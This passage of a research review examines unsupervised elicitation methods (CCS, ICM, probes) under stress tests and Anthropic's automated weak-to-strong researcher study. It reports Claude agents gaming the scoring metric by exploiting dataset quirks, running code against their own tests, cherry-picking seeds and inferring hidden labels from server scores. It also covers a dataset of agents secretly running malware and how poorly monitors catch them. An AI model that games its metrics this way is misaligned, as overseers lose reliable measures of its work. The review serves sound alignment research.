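| GSM8K with added features | Which of two solutions to a mathematics problem is more correct | One solution, chosen at random, has a professor's support, extra punctuation or a different tense | 8B |
| LIAR | Whether a political statement is factually correct | Statements also lean left or right, and the leaning is unrelated to correctness | 8B |
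| Civil Comments | Whether a comment on a news site has a given trait, such as sexual explicitness | Comments may have a competing trait, such as toxicity | 8B |
| GSM8K, unbalanced | Whether a solution is correct | Between 0% and 100% of the training solutions are correct | 8B |
| Ctrl-Z | Whether a sequence of computer commands is safe | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences are safe | 8B and 70B |
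| GSM8K with Political Ideologies | Whether a claim is correct | Some claims are political opinions with no correct answer | 70B |

The first three datasets test for misleading features. Farquhar and colleagues had already shown that planted words and opinions can mislead CCS. Canavan and colleagues wanted features closer to those that cause problems in practice, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. In the sycophancy version of GSM8K, the prompt includes a professor's numerical answer, which matches one of the two solutions. The professor is right half the time, so a method that always follows the professor scores 50%.

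LIAR and Civil Comments contain misleading features without any planted text. LIAR consists of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for both correctness and political stance. The prompt is a question about one or the other. A label-free method must infer from this wording alone which property the researcher wants, because it has no labelled examples.

Ctrl-Z comes from an earlier experiment on controlling AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini carried out a system administrator's tasks, either honestly or while secretly trying to download and run a dummy malware file. After filtering, the dataset has 3,438 sequences of ten commands, and about two-thirds of the sequences are safe. The test tasks do not appear in training. If the researchers used every safe training sequence, the 99% safe condition would contain only about 18 malicious sequences.

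The filtering left a shortcut in Ctrl-Z. In the original experiment, a weaker model sometimes replaced suspicious-looking commands with its own. These replacements appear in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A classifier that only detected the weaker model's commands would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one 58% of the time and tie otherwise, giving an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79. Nothing indicates that any method found this shortcut, but if it affected the scores below, it probably raised them.

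### Prompts, probes and ceilings

Each method could use the task's unlabelled examples, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a base model. The ceilings could use information about the misleading features, the balance of the labels and which claims had an answer, but the methods could not.

The prompting methods were zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting with random labels, bootstrapping, and few-shot prompting with gold labels, which served as the ceiling. Each scored a claim by the log-probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative answer. The researchers used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy at much lower cost.

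The probes were a random probe, CCS, PCA, an easy-to-hard probe, and a supervised probe as the ceiling. The easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled statements that one number is larger than another. Adding other simple facts to its training set made little difference in early tests. Every probe scores a claim by how far apart its two normalised activations lie along the probe's direction:

s = θ · (φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻)

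For each label-free probe, Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to choose which end of the direction means "true", keeping whichever gave the higher AUROC. The prompting methods did not get this help. They also used the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K, which may have put the easy-to-hard probe at a disadvantage. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, from layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on similar facts. But on negated versions of those facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

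### Methods follow the most salient feature

The professor's opinion cut the accuracy of most methods on GSM8K by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with altered punctuation, and within 2 with altered tense. Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features, so a label-free method is more likely to find it instead of truth. However, they inferred salience from the same accuracy drops it is meant to explain, and did not measure it separately. A direct test would measure how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounts for.

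Unlike the other two features, the professor is also a source of evidence. A careful reader unsure of the arithmetic would give some weight to a professor's answer, and would lose accuracy on this dataset, where the professor is no more accurate than chance. The drop therefore reflects both distraction and a reasonable response to misleading testimony, though the harm to someone relying on the method is the same in either case.

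The political statements in LIAR don't have this ambiguity. When prompted to judge whether a statement was left-wing, every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as intended. When prompted to judge whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes, one of the remedies the team tried, still matched the political labels better. On Civil Comments, every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when prompted only about explicitness.

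These results show what the methods found, which a fall in accuracy alone would not. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many PolitiFact statements are true. That ignorance would lower every method's score, but it would not make the predictions line up with political leaning.

The sun-poem task of Wen and colleagues had a different fault, since its prompt never named the preference. Here the prompt names the property and the model presumably understands the words, but most methods still return a different property. Canavan and colleagues ran these experiments only on the 8B base model, so it remains open whether a larger or instruction-tuned model would respond better to the wording.

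### Training on only wrong answers

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in a companion write-up, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that unbalanced training sets should hurt any probe that normalises as CCS does.

The problem is clearest when every training solution is wrong. Every text ending in "True" is then false, and every text ending in "False" is true, so separating truth from falsehood is the same as separating the two endings. After normalisation, both groups average zero, so a linear probe's raw output has the same average on both. If the probe's loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, its average loss on each group is at least the loss at that average output, so no linear probe can do better than one that gives every text the same output. In theory, a supervised probe trained on such data learns nothing, even though all its labels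 are correct, and it no longer provides a ceiling.

CCS and PCA did about as well as they did on balanced data, or better, when the GSM8K training set contained only incorrect solutions. They did significantly worse, as expected, when it contained only correct solutions.

One possible explanation is that normalisation removes the average of the truth signal but leaves its spread. In an invented example, the model represents half of the wrong solutions as glaringly wrong and half as only slightly wrong. Along the truth direction, the two texts of a pair lie at −1.6 and +1.6 for a glaring error and at −0.4 and +0.4 for a subtle one. Subtracting the group averages of −1 and +1 puts the glaring pair at −0.6 and +0.6 and the subtle pair at +0.6 and −0.6. PCA and CCS can still find the truth direction because the pairs differ along it and neither method minimises a convex loss against labels. If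 the model represents correct solutions as about equally convincing, a training set of only correct solutions has much less spread, which would fit the other half of the result. Measuring the spread for each kind of solution would test this conjecture.

The choice of metric also makes the result look better than it would in use. Written out in full, the probe's score is

s = θ · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) − θ · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

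The last term depends only on the training set, so it shifts every test score by the same amount and does not change their ranking or the AUROC. An unbalanced training set can therefore lower the AUROC only by leading the method to a worse direction θ. It can also shift the scores so far that a cut-off at zero is badly wrong, but the AUROC does not measure this error. In the example above, a cut-off at zero would classify every subtly wrong solution as correct.

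### Rare malicious commands

The Ctrl-Z results were much worse. With 99% or 100% safe training data, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which scored 0.87 on Llama 70B. That probe is not trained on the bash commands, so their label balance cannot affect it. On Llama 8B it scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data.

A direction learned from comparisons of numbers helps to identify malicious commands, which supports the idea that the larger model represents truth in a similar way across very different subjects. But this is one score on one dataset, and the misleading features in LIAR and Civil Comments still affected the same probe.

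Imbalance does not fully explain the poor results on Ctrl-Z, because scores were already low when half of the training sequences were safe. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths in this dataset, so a probe that sorts by length learns nothing about safety. The prompt may also have lowered scores, because it uses the special formatting of the Llama 3 chat models, and the base models tested are unlikely to have learned that format in pretraining. Since a stray space in the ICM prompts affected results, a plain-text version of the Ctrl-Z prompt would be worth testing.

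Even an AUROC of 0.87 is low for detecting malicious sequences. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow normal distributions with equal variance, and a monitor may flag only 1% of the safe ones, an AUROC of 0.75 would mean catching about 8% of the malicious sequences, and 0.87 would mean catching about 23%. Among 10,000 sequences of which 100 are malicious, the better monitor would catch about 23 of the malicious ones and raise 99 false alarms.

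### Confidence about political opinions

The last dataset mixes GSM8K solutions with political statements, such as the claim that the law should recognise a right to bear arms as part of personal liberty. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the statements as answers to questions, matching the GSM8K format, and to remove anything objectively right or wrong. A good method should give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to opinions. The ceilings had labels that identified the opinions. The prompt with gold labels marked them as "indeterminate", and the supervised probe trained with a target of 0.5 for them.

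Canavan and colleagues measured both the AUROC on the mathematics and the method's relative confidence. If G is the set of scores on GSM8K and P the set of scores on political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P,

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets of scores. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 16, the political scores have a variance of 1, and both average zero, relative confidence is 8 / 8.5, or 94%. If the two sets have the same distribution, it is 50%. If each set has a variance of 1 but their averages are 8 apart, as when a method separates mathematics from politics, it is 0.5 / 17, or 3%.

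Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. When the mathematics and political scores have equal averages, 60% means the mathematics scores have only about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the political scores. The methods therefore gave roughly as confident scores to contested political opinions as to mathematics.

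The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the examples by source, the most obvious difference between a mathematics solution and a political opinion. Bootstrapping ranked the mathematics solutions well but treated the opinions as ordinary factual claims and labelled every politically liberal answer as correct. A likely reason is its feedback loop. Once the prompt contains a few liberal answers labelled "True", the model is more likely to label the next one "True". Labelling every liberal answer as correct would also score well on mutual predictability.

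Whether a confident verdict is a mistake depends on what the label means. Alizadeh and colleagues scored ICM's moral judgements against crowd workers' answers, so a confident verdict that matched the crowd counted as correct. Canavan and colleagues would count a confident verdict on an opinion as a failure. The two standards are compatible because people agree on many everyday moral questions but disagree on gun laws. But without labels, only the prompt can indicate which standard applies, and the prompt for the political claims was the same as the one for mathematics.

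Opinions are also an imperfect substitute for questions that are too hard for the model. A hard scientific question has an answer that the model does not know, whereas the claim about gun rights has none. A method could score better on this dataset by learning to recognise opinions from their wording, and still be overconfident about hard questions.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ideas to make the methods more robust. The first combines label-free methods with easy labelled data. Label-free methods find salient features in the hard task but may find the wrong one, while easy-to-hard methods learn the right concept on an easy task but may not carry it over to the hard one. The simplest combination trains one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and the supervised loss on the easy ones.

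The second idea is ensembling, which means adding up the scores of many probes in the hope that some of them track truth. The researchers used 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions and weighted them in two ways. Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and otherwise −1, which reverses its scores so that the probes don't cancel out. The other scheme combines ensembling with the first idea by giving each probe a weight proportional to e^(10a), where a is its AUROC on the easy labelled data. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 then counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

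The best result for either idea was on LIAR, where the PCA ensembles did not follow political leaning when the prompt asked about facts. They did follow toxicity on Civil Comments, and neither idea raised any method above 0.75 on the unbalanced Ctrl-Z data. On the mixed dataset of mathematics and politics, the PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels ranked the mathematics solutions poorly. A user without labels could not tell in advance whether a task resembled LIAR or Civil Comments, so a remedy that works on only one of them offers little protection.

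If most of the probes respond mainly to political leaning, consensus weighting will favor political leaning, and the probes that track truth will have little effect. Weighting by easy labels should exclude such features better, but only if the easy data contains them. Comparisons of numbers involve no politics or toxicity, so a probe that mixes truth with political leaning may do well on them and keep a high weight.

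On the sycophancy data, rescaling the probes so that their scores had equal variance made the ensembles worse. Cluster normalisation gave no appreciable improvement, although it had helped CCS in Laurito and colleagues' test with Alice's stated opinion. The difference may lie in the prompts. Alice's opinion was one of two words, so the prompts fell into two groups that a clustering method could find. The professor's answer was a different number for each problem, so the prompts had no such obvious groups.

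### What the experiments leave out

The tests did not include methods that fine-tune the model or methods from weak-to-strong generalisation, so they do not cover ICM with fine-tuning or the confidence loss from the OpenAI experiments. Both reinforce a model's existing beliefs, so there is reason to expect similar trouble with salient features, but their scores on these datasets are unknown. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is unrealistic, and that the two differ so much that some methods could easily sort examples by source. They did not study models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, or consistency conditions more sophisticated than those of CCS and bootstrapping.

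The researchers suggest correcting imbalance by resampling the data with rough labels from a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, but they did not test this. Evidence from labelled probes suggests that the amount of resampling matters. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that multiplying the rare examples three to five times tended to improve spam detection on a dataset the probe had not been trained on, while higher ratios did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. Resampling without true labels would also inherit the weak classifier's errors. If zero-shot prompting responds to a misleading feature, resampling by its labels would balance the data by that feature instead of by truth.

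No later work appears to have reported scores on these datasets by October 2026, so the results come from one team using Llama models released in 2024. Someone with a more capable base model could rerun the experiments fairly easily, since the team has published its code and data.

### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues mainly warn that researchers who validate a method only on benchmarks like GSM8K or standard preference data will probably overestimate its performance on tasks with misleading features, rare positives or unanswerable questions. With no answer key during deployment, they would not discover the error until the method failed badly.

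An informal contest in spring 2026 shows the difficulty on a small scale. The LessWrong post *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes a fill-in-the-blank exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong by default but could complete correctly with some prodding. Participants had to get the right answers out of the model without knowing any Greek. None of the techniques they tried worked, and the post's author succeeded only by knowing what to ask about. A newer model, Opus 4.7, solved the exercise on its first attempt. Without the author's knowledge of Greek, nobody could have told which attempts had failed.

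The warning has some limits, because developers can create cases with known answers by having a model attack a system on purpose, as the Ctrl-Z experiment did, and then test whether the method catches the attacks. This test would have exposed every method that scored below 0.75. But planted attacks reveal only the weaknesses their designers thought to include, and real attacks may look different. Canavan and colleagues similarly caution that a method could do well on all of their datasets and still fail on a real task for an unforeseen reason.

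## Automated researchers optimising the performance gap recovered

A benchmark with an answer key can overstate how well a method works, and the risk grows when researchers optimise the benchmark score directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had copies of Anthropic's Claude model optimise performance gap recovered (PGR) on the open problem of getting a strong model's full ability out of it using only a weak model's supervision. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and submitted the results for scoring. They could use label-free methods as well as weak labels. Jiaxin Wen, the first author, had also led the ICM paper.

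The researchers chose this problem because progress on it can be scored. An agent can try hundreds of ideas unattended only if it can find out which ones worked. Jan Leike, one of the co-authors, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that PGR can measure progress in weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation, whereas researchers do not know how to reliably evaluate tasks like applying research taste.

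### Nine agents and a scoring server

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model about eight times its size. The teacher did better than chance on every task, the gap between the two models was large, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

The researchers built three yes-or-no tasks: choosing the better of two chat replies, checking solutions to mathematics problems, and checking computer programs. Each task had two test sets, one similar to the training data and one different. For chat, the training data and the similar test set came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human preferences, and the different test set came from the reward-model benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. For programs, the different test set contained harder problems than the similar one.

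Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own isolated sandbox. They had code for training models, working versions of earlier methods, a forum for sharing findings and a store for sharing code. Human researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Agents could submit any number of times.

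Each agent also started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents without suggestions reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline, well below the result with suggestions.

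### The human baseline

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four known methods by hand:

- training the student on the teacher's labels
- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, in a version that starts from the student's zero-shot answers
- critic training, in which the student learns to write critiques that help the teacher to judge

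The best of these four methods scored 0.23 on the chat task, so unsupervised elicitation, which was one of them, scored at most that. Wen and colleagues plot the scores in a chart but don't state this one in the text. They also tested zero-shot prompting, with the kind of optimised prompt that the ICM paper used for its floor.

This is a poor result for unsupervised elicitation, given that ICM had come within about a point of gold labels on two benchmarks, but the two results are hard to compare. The student here has 4 billion parameters, half as many as the smallest Llama model in the ICM experiments, and half the test consists of unfamiliar kinds of data. The floor is also a trained teacher, not a zero-shot prompt, so a label-free method could improve a good deal on zero-shot prompting and still have a PGR near zero. Judging by its name, the baseline also seems closer to bootstrapping than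 to ICM's search.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. At that score, a student trained without correct labels does nearly as well as the same model trained with them. The work took about 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

Wen and colleagues' comparison supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the agents "outperform human researchers", because the two people were tuning existing methods while the agents were looking for new ones. The agents also started with the human baselines already written, and spent far more hours on the problem than two people can work in a week.

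The case studies do not spell out the method that scored 0.97. They describe five others:

| Method | PGR | What it takes from the student without labels | What it takes from the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | A CCS direction, and agreement between its answers when the replies swap places | The direction's sign, the weight of each example and the first round of training |
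| Posterior labels | 0.78 | Its zero-shot preferences under several prompts | Evidence, discounted by the teacher's estimated error rates |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Which examples it represents as similar | Training labels for the half of the data where they fit those similarities |
| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | Nothing | Training labels, with the most confident half first |
| Learnability smoothing | 0.62 | How much its error on each example falls during training | Training labels, softened where the student learns little |

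The curriculum's score is surprisingly high. The student makes two passes over the labels the teacher is most confident about, then three over all of them at half the learning rate. One of the human baselines also trained on confident weak labels and scored at most 0.23. If changing the schedule adds 0.45 or more, the human tuning probably left a lot of room for improvement, or the agents' scores benefited from having many attempts.

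### A CCS probe with weak labels for a sign

The best method in the table puts CCS, the oldest label-free technique in this literature, to a new use. It makes contrast pairs by showing each pair of replies in both orders, trains a CCS probe on each layer of the student, and keeps the layer with the lowest loss. Choosing the layer this way needs no labels, unlike the layer choice in the ICM paper's comparison with CCS.

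The agents' method uses whichever of the probe's two readings agrees with the weak teacher on most examples, whereas Burns and colleagues chose between them using test accuracy. If the probe has found the intended feature, comparing the readings with a teacher that is right 60% of the time would almost always identify the correct one over a large dataset.

The method then weights the training examples. Where the probe and the teacher agree, an example's weight is the higher of their two confidences. Where they disagree, it is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number. With a multiplier of 0.1, confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 give a weight of 0.9 if the two agree and 0.07 if they disagree. The student trains once on examples sampled according to these weights.

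The last stage of training uses no labels at all. An evolution strategy makes small random changes to a limited set of the student's weights and moves towards the changes that raise a fitness score. For each of 200 unlabelled examples, let p be the probability that the first reply is better and p′ the same probability, for the reply now in first place, after the two swap places. The fitness is the average of

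(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the first factor is 0.9 and the second is 0.8, giving a score of 0.72. A student that always prefers whichever reply comes first, with p and p′ both 0.9, scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A student that always answers 0.5 scores 0. The two factors serve the same purposes as the consistency and confidence losses in CCS, but they shape the student's own answers instead of a probe.

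They also have the same weakness, since a rule that prefers longer replies can score as well as one that prefers more helpful replies. Only the earlier training on weak labels points the student towards the intended rule, much as weak labels do early in training with OpenAI's confidence loss. The score of 0.93 is therefore evidence for combining label-free signals with weak labels, but it does not show that those signals would work alone.

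The finished method repeats all of this with 16 random seeds and averages the models' answers over both orders, dropping outliers. Averaging usually improves accuracy whatever the labels. If the ceiling comes from a single gold-label model answering once, some of the 0.93 comes from averaging, and averaging gold-label models in the same way would raise the ceiling. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues made a similar adjustment to their ceiling when extra training improved their reward models.

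### Two other ways of using the student's judgement

The posterior method assumes that the teacher's reliability varies from example to example. It collects the untrained student's preferences under several prompts, then uses features such as the teacher's confidence and the stability of the student's answers to estimate how often the teacher errs on each kind of example.

Suppose the student gives an 80% chance that reply A is better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher picks B in 70% of cases where B is better and in 40% where A is better, Bayes' rule gives a probability for A of

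(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.70

The method keeps the student's label. With a better teacher, whose rates are 90% and 10%, the probability falls to 0.31 and the label changes to B. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method repeats the estimate twice using the trained student's predictions.

The overlap method keeps a weak label if it can be predicted from the student's internal representation. One of its tests fits a probe to the weak labels of some examples and checks whether it predicts the weak labels of others. Another checks whether neighbouring examples share a label. The idea is close to ICM's mutual predictability, applied here to filtering labels supplied from outside, although Wen and colleagues call it "alien", meaning that people would be unlikely to think of it. Roger had already tried a probe version of the ICM search.

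The three highest-scoring methods in the table all use what the student represents before training, and the curriculum, which does not, scores lower. Five selected examples can't establish a pattern, but they fit the premise of unsupervised elicitation, that the student already has much of the knowledge its teacher lacks.

### Other datasets

The agents optimised only the chat task, so the researchers could use mathematics and coding tasks to test whether the ideas carried over. They tested two methods, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the design. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at coding.

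Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method's reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate on programs than on mathematics. ICM had the same limitation on the poems about the sun.

Averaging PGR over tasks can mislead, since the same method with the same two models recovered 0.97 of the performance gap on one task and 0.47 on another. The three tasks are also alike in ways that favour these methods, because the researchers removed obvious patterns from the data, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. Nobody has reported running the agents' methods on the datasets that Canavan and colleagues built with misleading features and rare positives, where CCS did badly.

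### A trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried the posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Their best configuration raised the score on the held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

*Automated alignment researchers* calls the method in this trial the agents' "most effective", but according to the technical report it was the posterior method, which scored 0.78. So the trial does not show how the method that scored 0.97, or the CCS method, which scored 0.93, would perform on a production model.

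The technical report attributes this result to the student's initial preferences. The base model's choices between replies were too weak a signal to correct the labels, and with an uninformative prior, the calculation above returns little more than the teacher's label. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, because they only asked the model to answer with a single letter, A or B. This is plausible, because the ICM team trained a fairly accurate reward model on labels from Claude 4 Sonnet, so the model does seem to have useful preferences, although the data and method were different.

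PGR on the small models did not reveal this problem, because PGR measures how much of the performance gap a method closes, not the conditions it needs. A researcher choosing a method for a new model would learn more from the student's zero-shot accuracy on the task, if it can be measured, than from the PGR on another pair of models.

### Scores without elicitation

Some of the agents raised their PGR in ways that had nothing to do with supervising or eliciting anything. Wen and colleagues found four kinds of gaming, none of which they had predicted:

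- On mathematics and programs, agents used patterns in how the researchers had assembled the data, such as the most common answer to a problem usually being right.
- On programs, they ran the code against tests of their own and read off the verdict.
- They tried many random seeds and kept the ones that happened to score well.
- They used the scores that the server returned to work out some of the hidden labels.

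Because of the first two, the researchers kept mathematics and programs out of the search. Running a program is a proper way to check it in ordinary software work. But if an agent does this, the student's accuracy is no longer evidence of what the student knew, and the technique would not help with answers that no test can check. PGR measures only the accuracy of the final predictions, so a higher PGR can come from knowledge elicited from the student or from information that came in some other way.

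Testing on unfamiliar data is the usual safeguard against methods that exploit a quirk of one dataset, but the agents' shortcuts on mathematics and programs also worked on the second test sets. The researchers had built those sets from different problems but in much the same way as the first test sets.

Choosing lucky seeds inflates a score even when every method is legitimate. Suppose an agent submits 100 versions of a method whose true PGR is 0.90, and chance moves each score by about 0.03. The best of the 100 will score about 0.975 on average. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the 0.94 and 0.47 from the transfer tests are better measures of how well the method works.

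Anthropic states that it detected these entries and disqualified them. Limiting submissions was impractical because the gaming stopped only at very strict limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and kept gaming in the same ways. People who develop label-free methods also check them repeatedly against the answers, as the OpenAI team admitted doing, but the agents did so faster and without restraint in using the test set.

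### When the measure becomes the target

The UK's AI Security Institute used the April study as an example of early automated research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a stage where agents optimise alignment metrics while people judge whether the results hold outside the experiment and whether the agents are improving the metric without improving what it is meant to measure. Their main concern is that optimisation leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers in the April study could catch many errors because they had correct labels for every task and the methods were simple enough to read.

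The need for correct labels also limits the approach. *Automated alignment researchers* proposes that a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects could train agents to do research tasks that nobody can score. Such tasks have no gold-label model and therefore no PGR, so the evidence for using the method on them has to come from tasks where PGR can be measured. The coding result and the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that success on those tasks is not yet strong evidence of success elsewhere.

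A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), replaced the gold-label ceiling with a perfect benchmark score and had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, but optimising a single benchmark did not produce a result that generalised.

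## Which scores can be compared, and which questions the baselines leave out

The automated researchers' best method recovered 0.97 of a performance gap, and ICM closed 96% of one on GSM8K. These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models, tasks, floors and ceilings. The table lists these for the main studies, and its last column shows where correct labels influenced the methods, their settings or the reported score.

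| Study | Models | Task | Label balance | Training set | Floor | Ceiling | Labels used in selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS (2022) | Six, including GPT-J and T5 | Two-way questions | Even | Up to 600 questions per dataset | Zero-shot prompting | Linear probe trained on gold labels | Choice between a probe's two readings |
| Weak-to-strong (2023) | Base models of the GPT-4 family | Yes-or-no questions, chess moves, chat preferences | Roughly even on yes-or-no questions | Half of each dataset, weakly labelled | Weak supervisor | Same model fine-tuned on gold labels | Repeated checks during development |
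| ICM, Wen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | True-or-false claims, two-way comparisons | Roughly even | 2,048 to 2,560 examples | Zero-shot prompting | Same model with gold labels (human labels on Alpaca) | Grouping of TruthfulQA answers |
| Cheap methods, Shrivastava and colleagues | As for ICM | As for ICM | Roughly even | About 2,000 or 30,000 examples | Zero-shot prompting or untrained model | Same model with gold labels | Grouping of TruthfulQA answers |
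| Stress tests, Canavan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Two-way, some with no right answer | From no correct examples to all correct | About 2,750 command sequences on Ctrl-Z before rebalancing | Zero-shot prompting, random labels, random probe | Gold-label prompt, supervised probe | Probe layer, and each probe's reading |
| Automated researchers (April 2026) | Qwen 0.5B teacher, 4B student | Chat preferences, mathematics, programs | Even for programs | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 for chat | Weak teacher | Same student with gold labels | Unlimited scoring on the test set |
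| Moral judgement, Alizadeh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 13B | True-or-false moral claims | Not reported | 2,024 Norm Bank items, 1,024 per ETHICS theory | Zero-shot prompting | Chat models fine-tuned on human labels | None reported |

### Which pairs can be compared

The scores for ICM and the low-compute methods are the easiest to compare, because Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same datasets, base models and training-set sizes and mainly changed the method. But they used a corrected prompt for their own methods and copied ICM's scores from the original paper, so a difference of a point or two means little. The author-gender scores can't be compared, because the two teams' zero-shot baselines differ by about ten points.

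GSM8K appears in three of the studies, but its scores are on different scales. Llama 8B reaches about 68% with gold labels in its prompt as worked examples and 78.1% after fine-tuning on them. ICM's 77.0% also comes from fine-tuning. With the gold-label prompt as the ceiling and zero-shot accuracy of about 51% as the floor, ICM would have closed (77 − 51) / (68 − 51), or 153%, of the gap.

Canavan and colleagues reused the ICM team's GSM8K solutions but filtered them so that every question had one correct and one incorrect solution. In the tests with misleading features, the model saw both solutions and chose the more correct one, whereas in ICM the model judged one solution at a time. For the unbalanced version, they reported AUROC instead of accuracy. Their scores are therefore best compared with one another, for example before and after adding the professor's opinion.

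Two results from the same paper may not be comparable either. Fine-tuning Llama on GPT-4o's labels gave 75.1% on GSM8K, just below ICM, but 81.9% on TruthfulQA, nine points below. ICM had the help of the leaky consistency rule and GPT-4o's labels apparently did not, so the nine-point gap doesn't establish that Llama 70B contains knowledge about misconceptions that GPT-4o does not apply. Applying the same rule to both sets of labels would show how much of the gap comes from the leak.

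The 2023 and 2026 weak-to-strong studies calculate PGR with the same formula, and both include chat preferences. On this task, OpenAI's student models usually recovered about 10% of the gap in 2023, and the automated researchers reached 97% in 2026. The models, the data and the size gap between teacher and student all changed, so the increase cannot be credited to the new methods alone. The rise from the human baseline of 23% to 97% is a better measure of what the automated researchers added, although their unlimited submissions inflate it.

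The 24% of the gap that CCS closed in 2022 and the 96% that ICM closed on GSM8K are the least comparable figures, because the models and datasets differ and the ceiling for CCS was a probe instead of a fine-tuned model. Wen and colleagues ran CCS on their own benchmarks, which gives a closer comparison.

### What a shared measure made possible

Shared tasks and ceilings let researchers check ICM quickly. Shrivastava and colleagues could compare bootstrapping directly with it, and they probably would not have noticed the stray space or the TruthfulQA leak if they had built their own tasks and prompts. Canavan and colleagues built three of their six datasets from the GSM8K solutions. They ran each method on the same problems with and without the professor's opinion, so they could attribute the loss of accuracy to the opinion.

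PGR has also been used outside weak-to-strong generalisation, where the term originated. Fabien Roger reported "~100% PGR" for his probe version of ICM, which had no weak supervisor, in a description he posted under Wen and colleagues' announcement. From the percentage alone, readers could tell that the probe had come close to its supervised ceiling, but not what floor he had used.

Commenters on Shrivastava and colleagues' post discussed what evidence would justify using such a method. One worried that researchers would settle for the smallest fix that solved most of the latest benchmark. Another, apparently one of the post's authors, replied that solving 90% of the problem could be valuable if the method did so across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, without exploiting differences between the benchmarks and reality. Meeting that standard requires shared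 tests, because nobody can show that a result holds across several groups' benchmarks if each group measures something different.

### What an answer key leaves out

Almost every task in the table asks for one of two answers, with chess the main exception. Wen and colleagues say they focus on classification because a classifier can serve as the reward model when reinforcement learning trains a model on open-ended tasks, as they did with their chat assistant. This is a good reason to study classifiers, but accuracy on existing replies is not enough to show how well a classifier will work as a reward model, since reinforcement learning can exploit its mistakes.

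Comparing a method with gold labels also rewards it only for finding the distinction that the labels mark. If it finds another coherent distinction, its score depends on how well that distinction happens to match the labels. For example, a commenter's replication of ICM on moral dilemmas found a distinction between restraint and assertiveness. Wen and colleagues suggest that people could write a list of principles for an assistant and use ICM to label which replies follow each principle better. People would still have to check whether the model interprets each principle as intended, and none of the baselines in the table measures how often it does.

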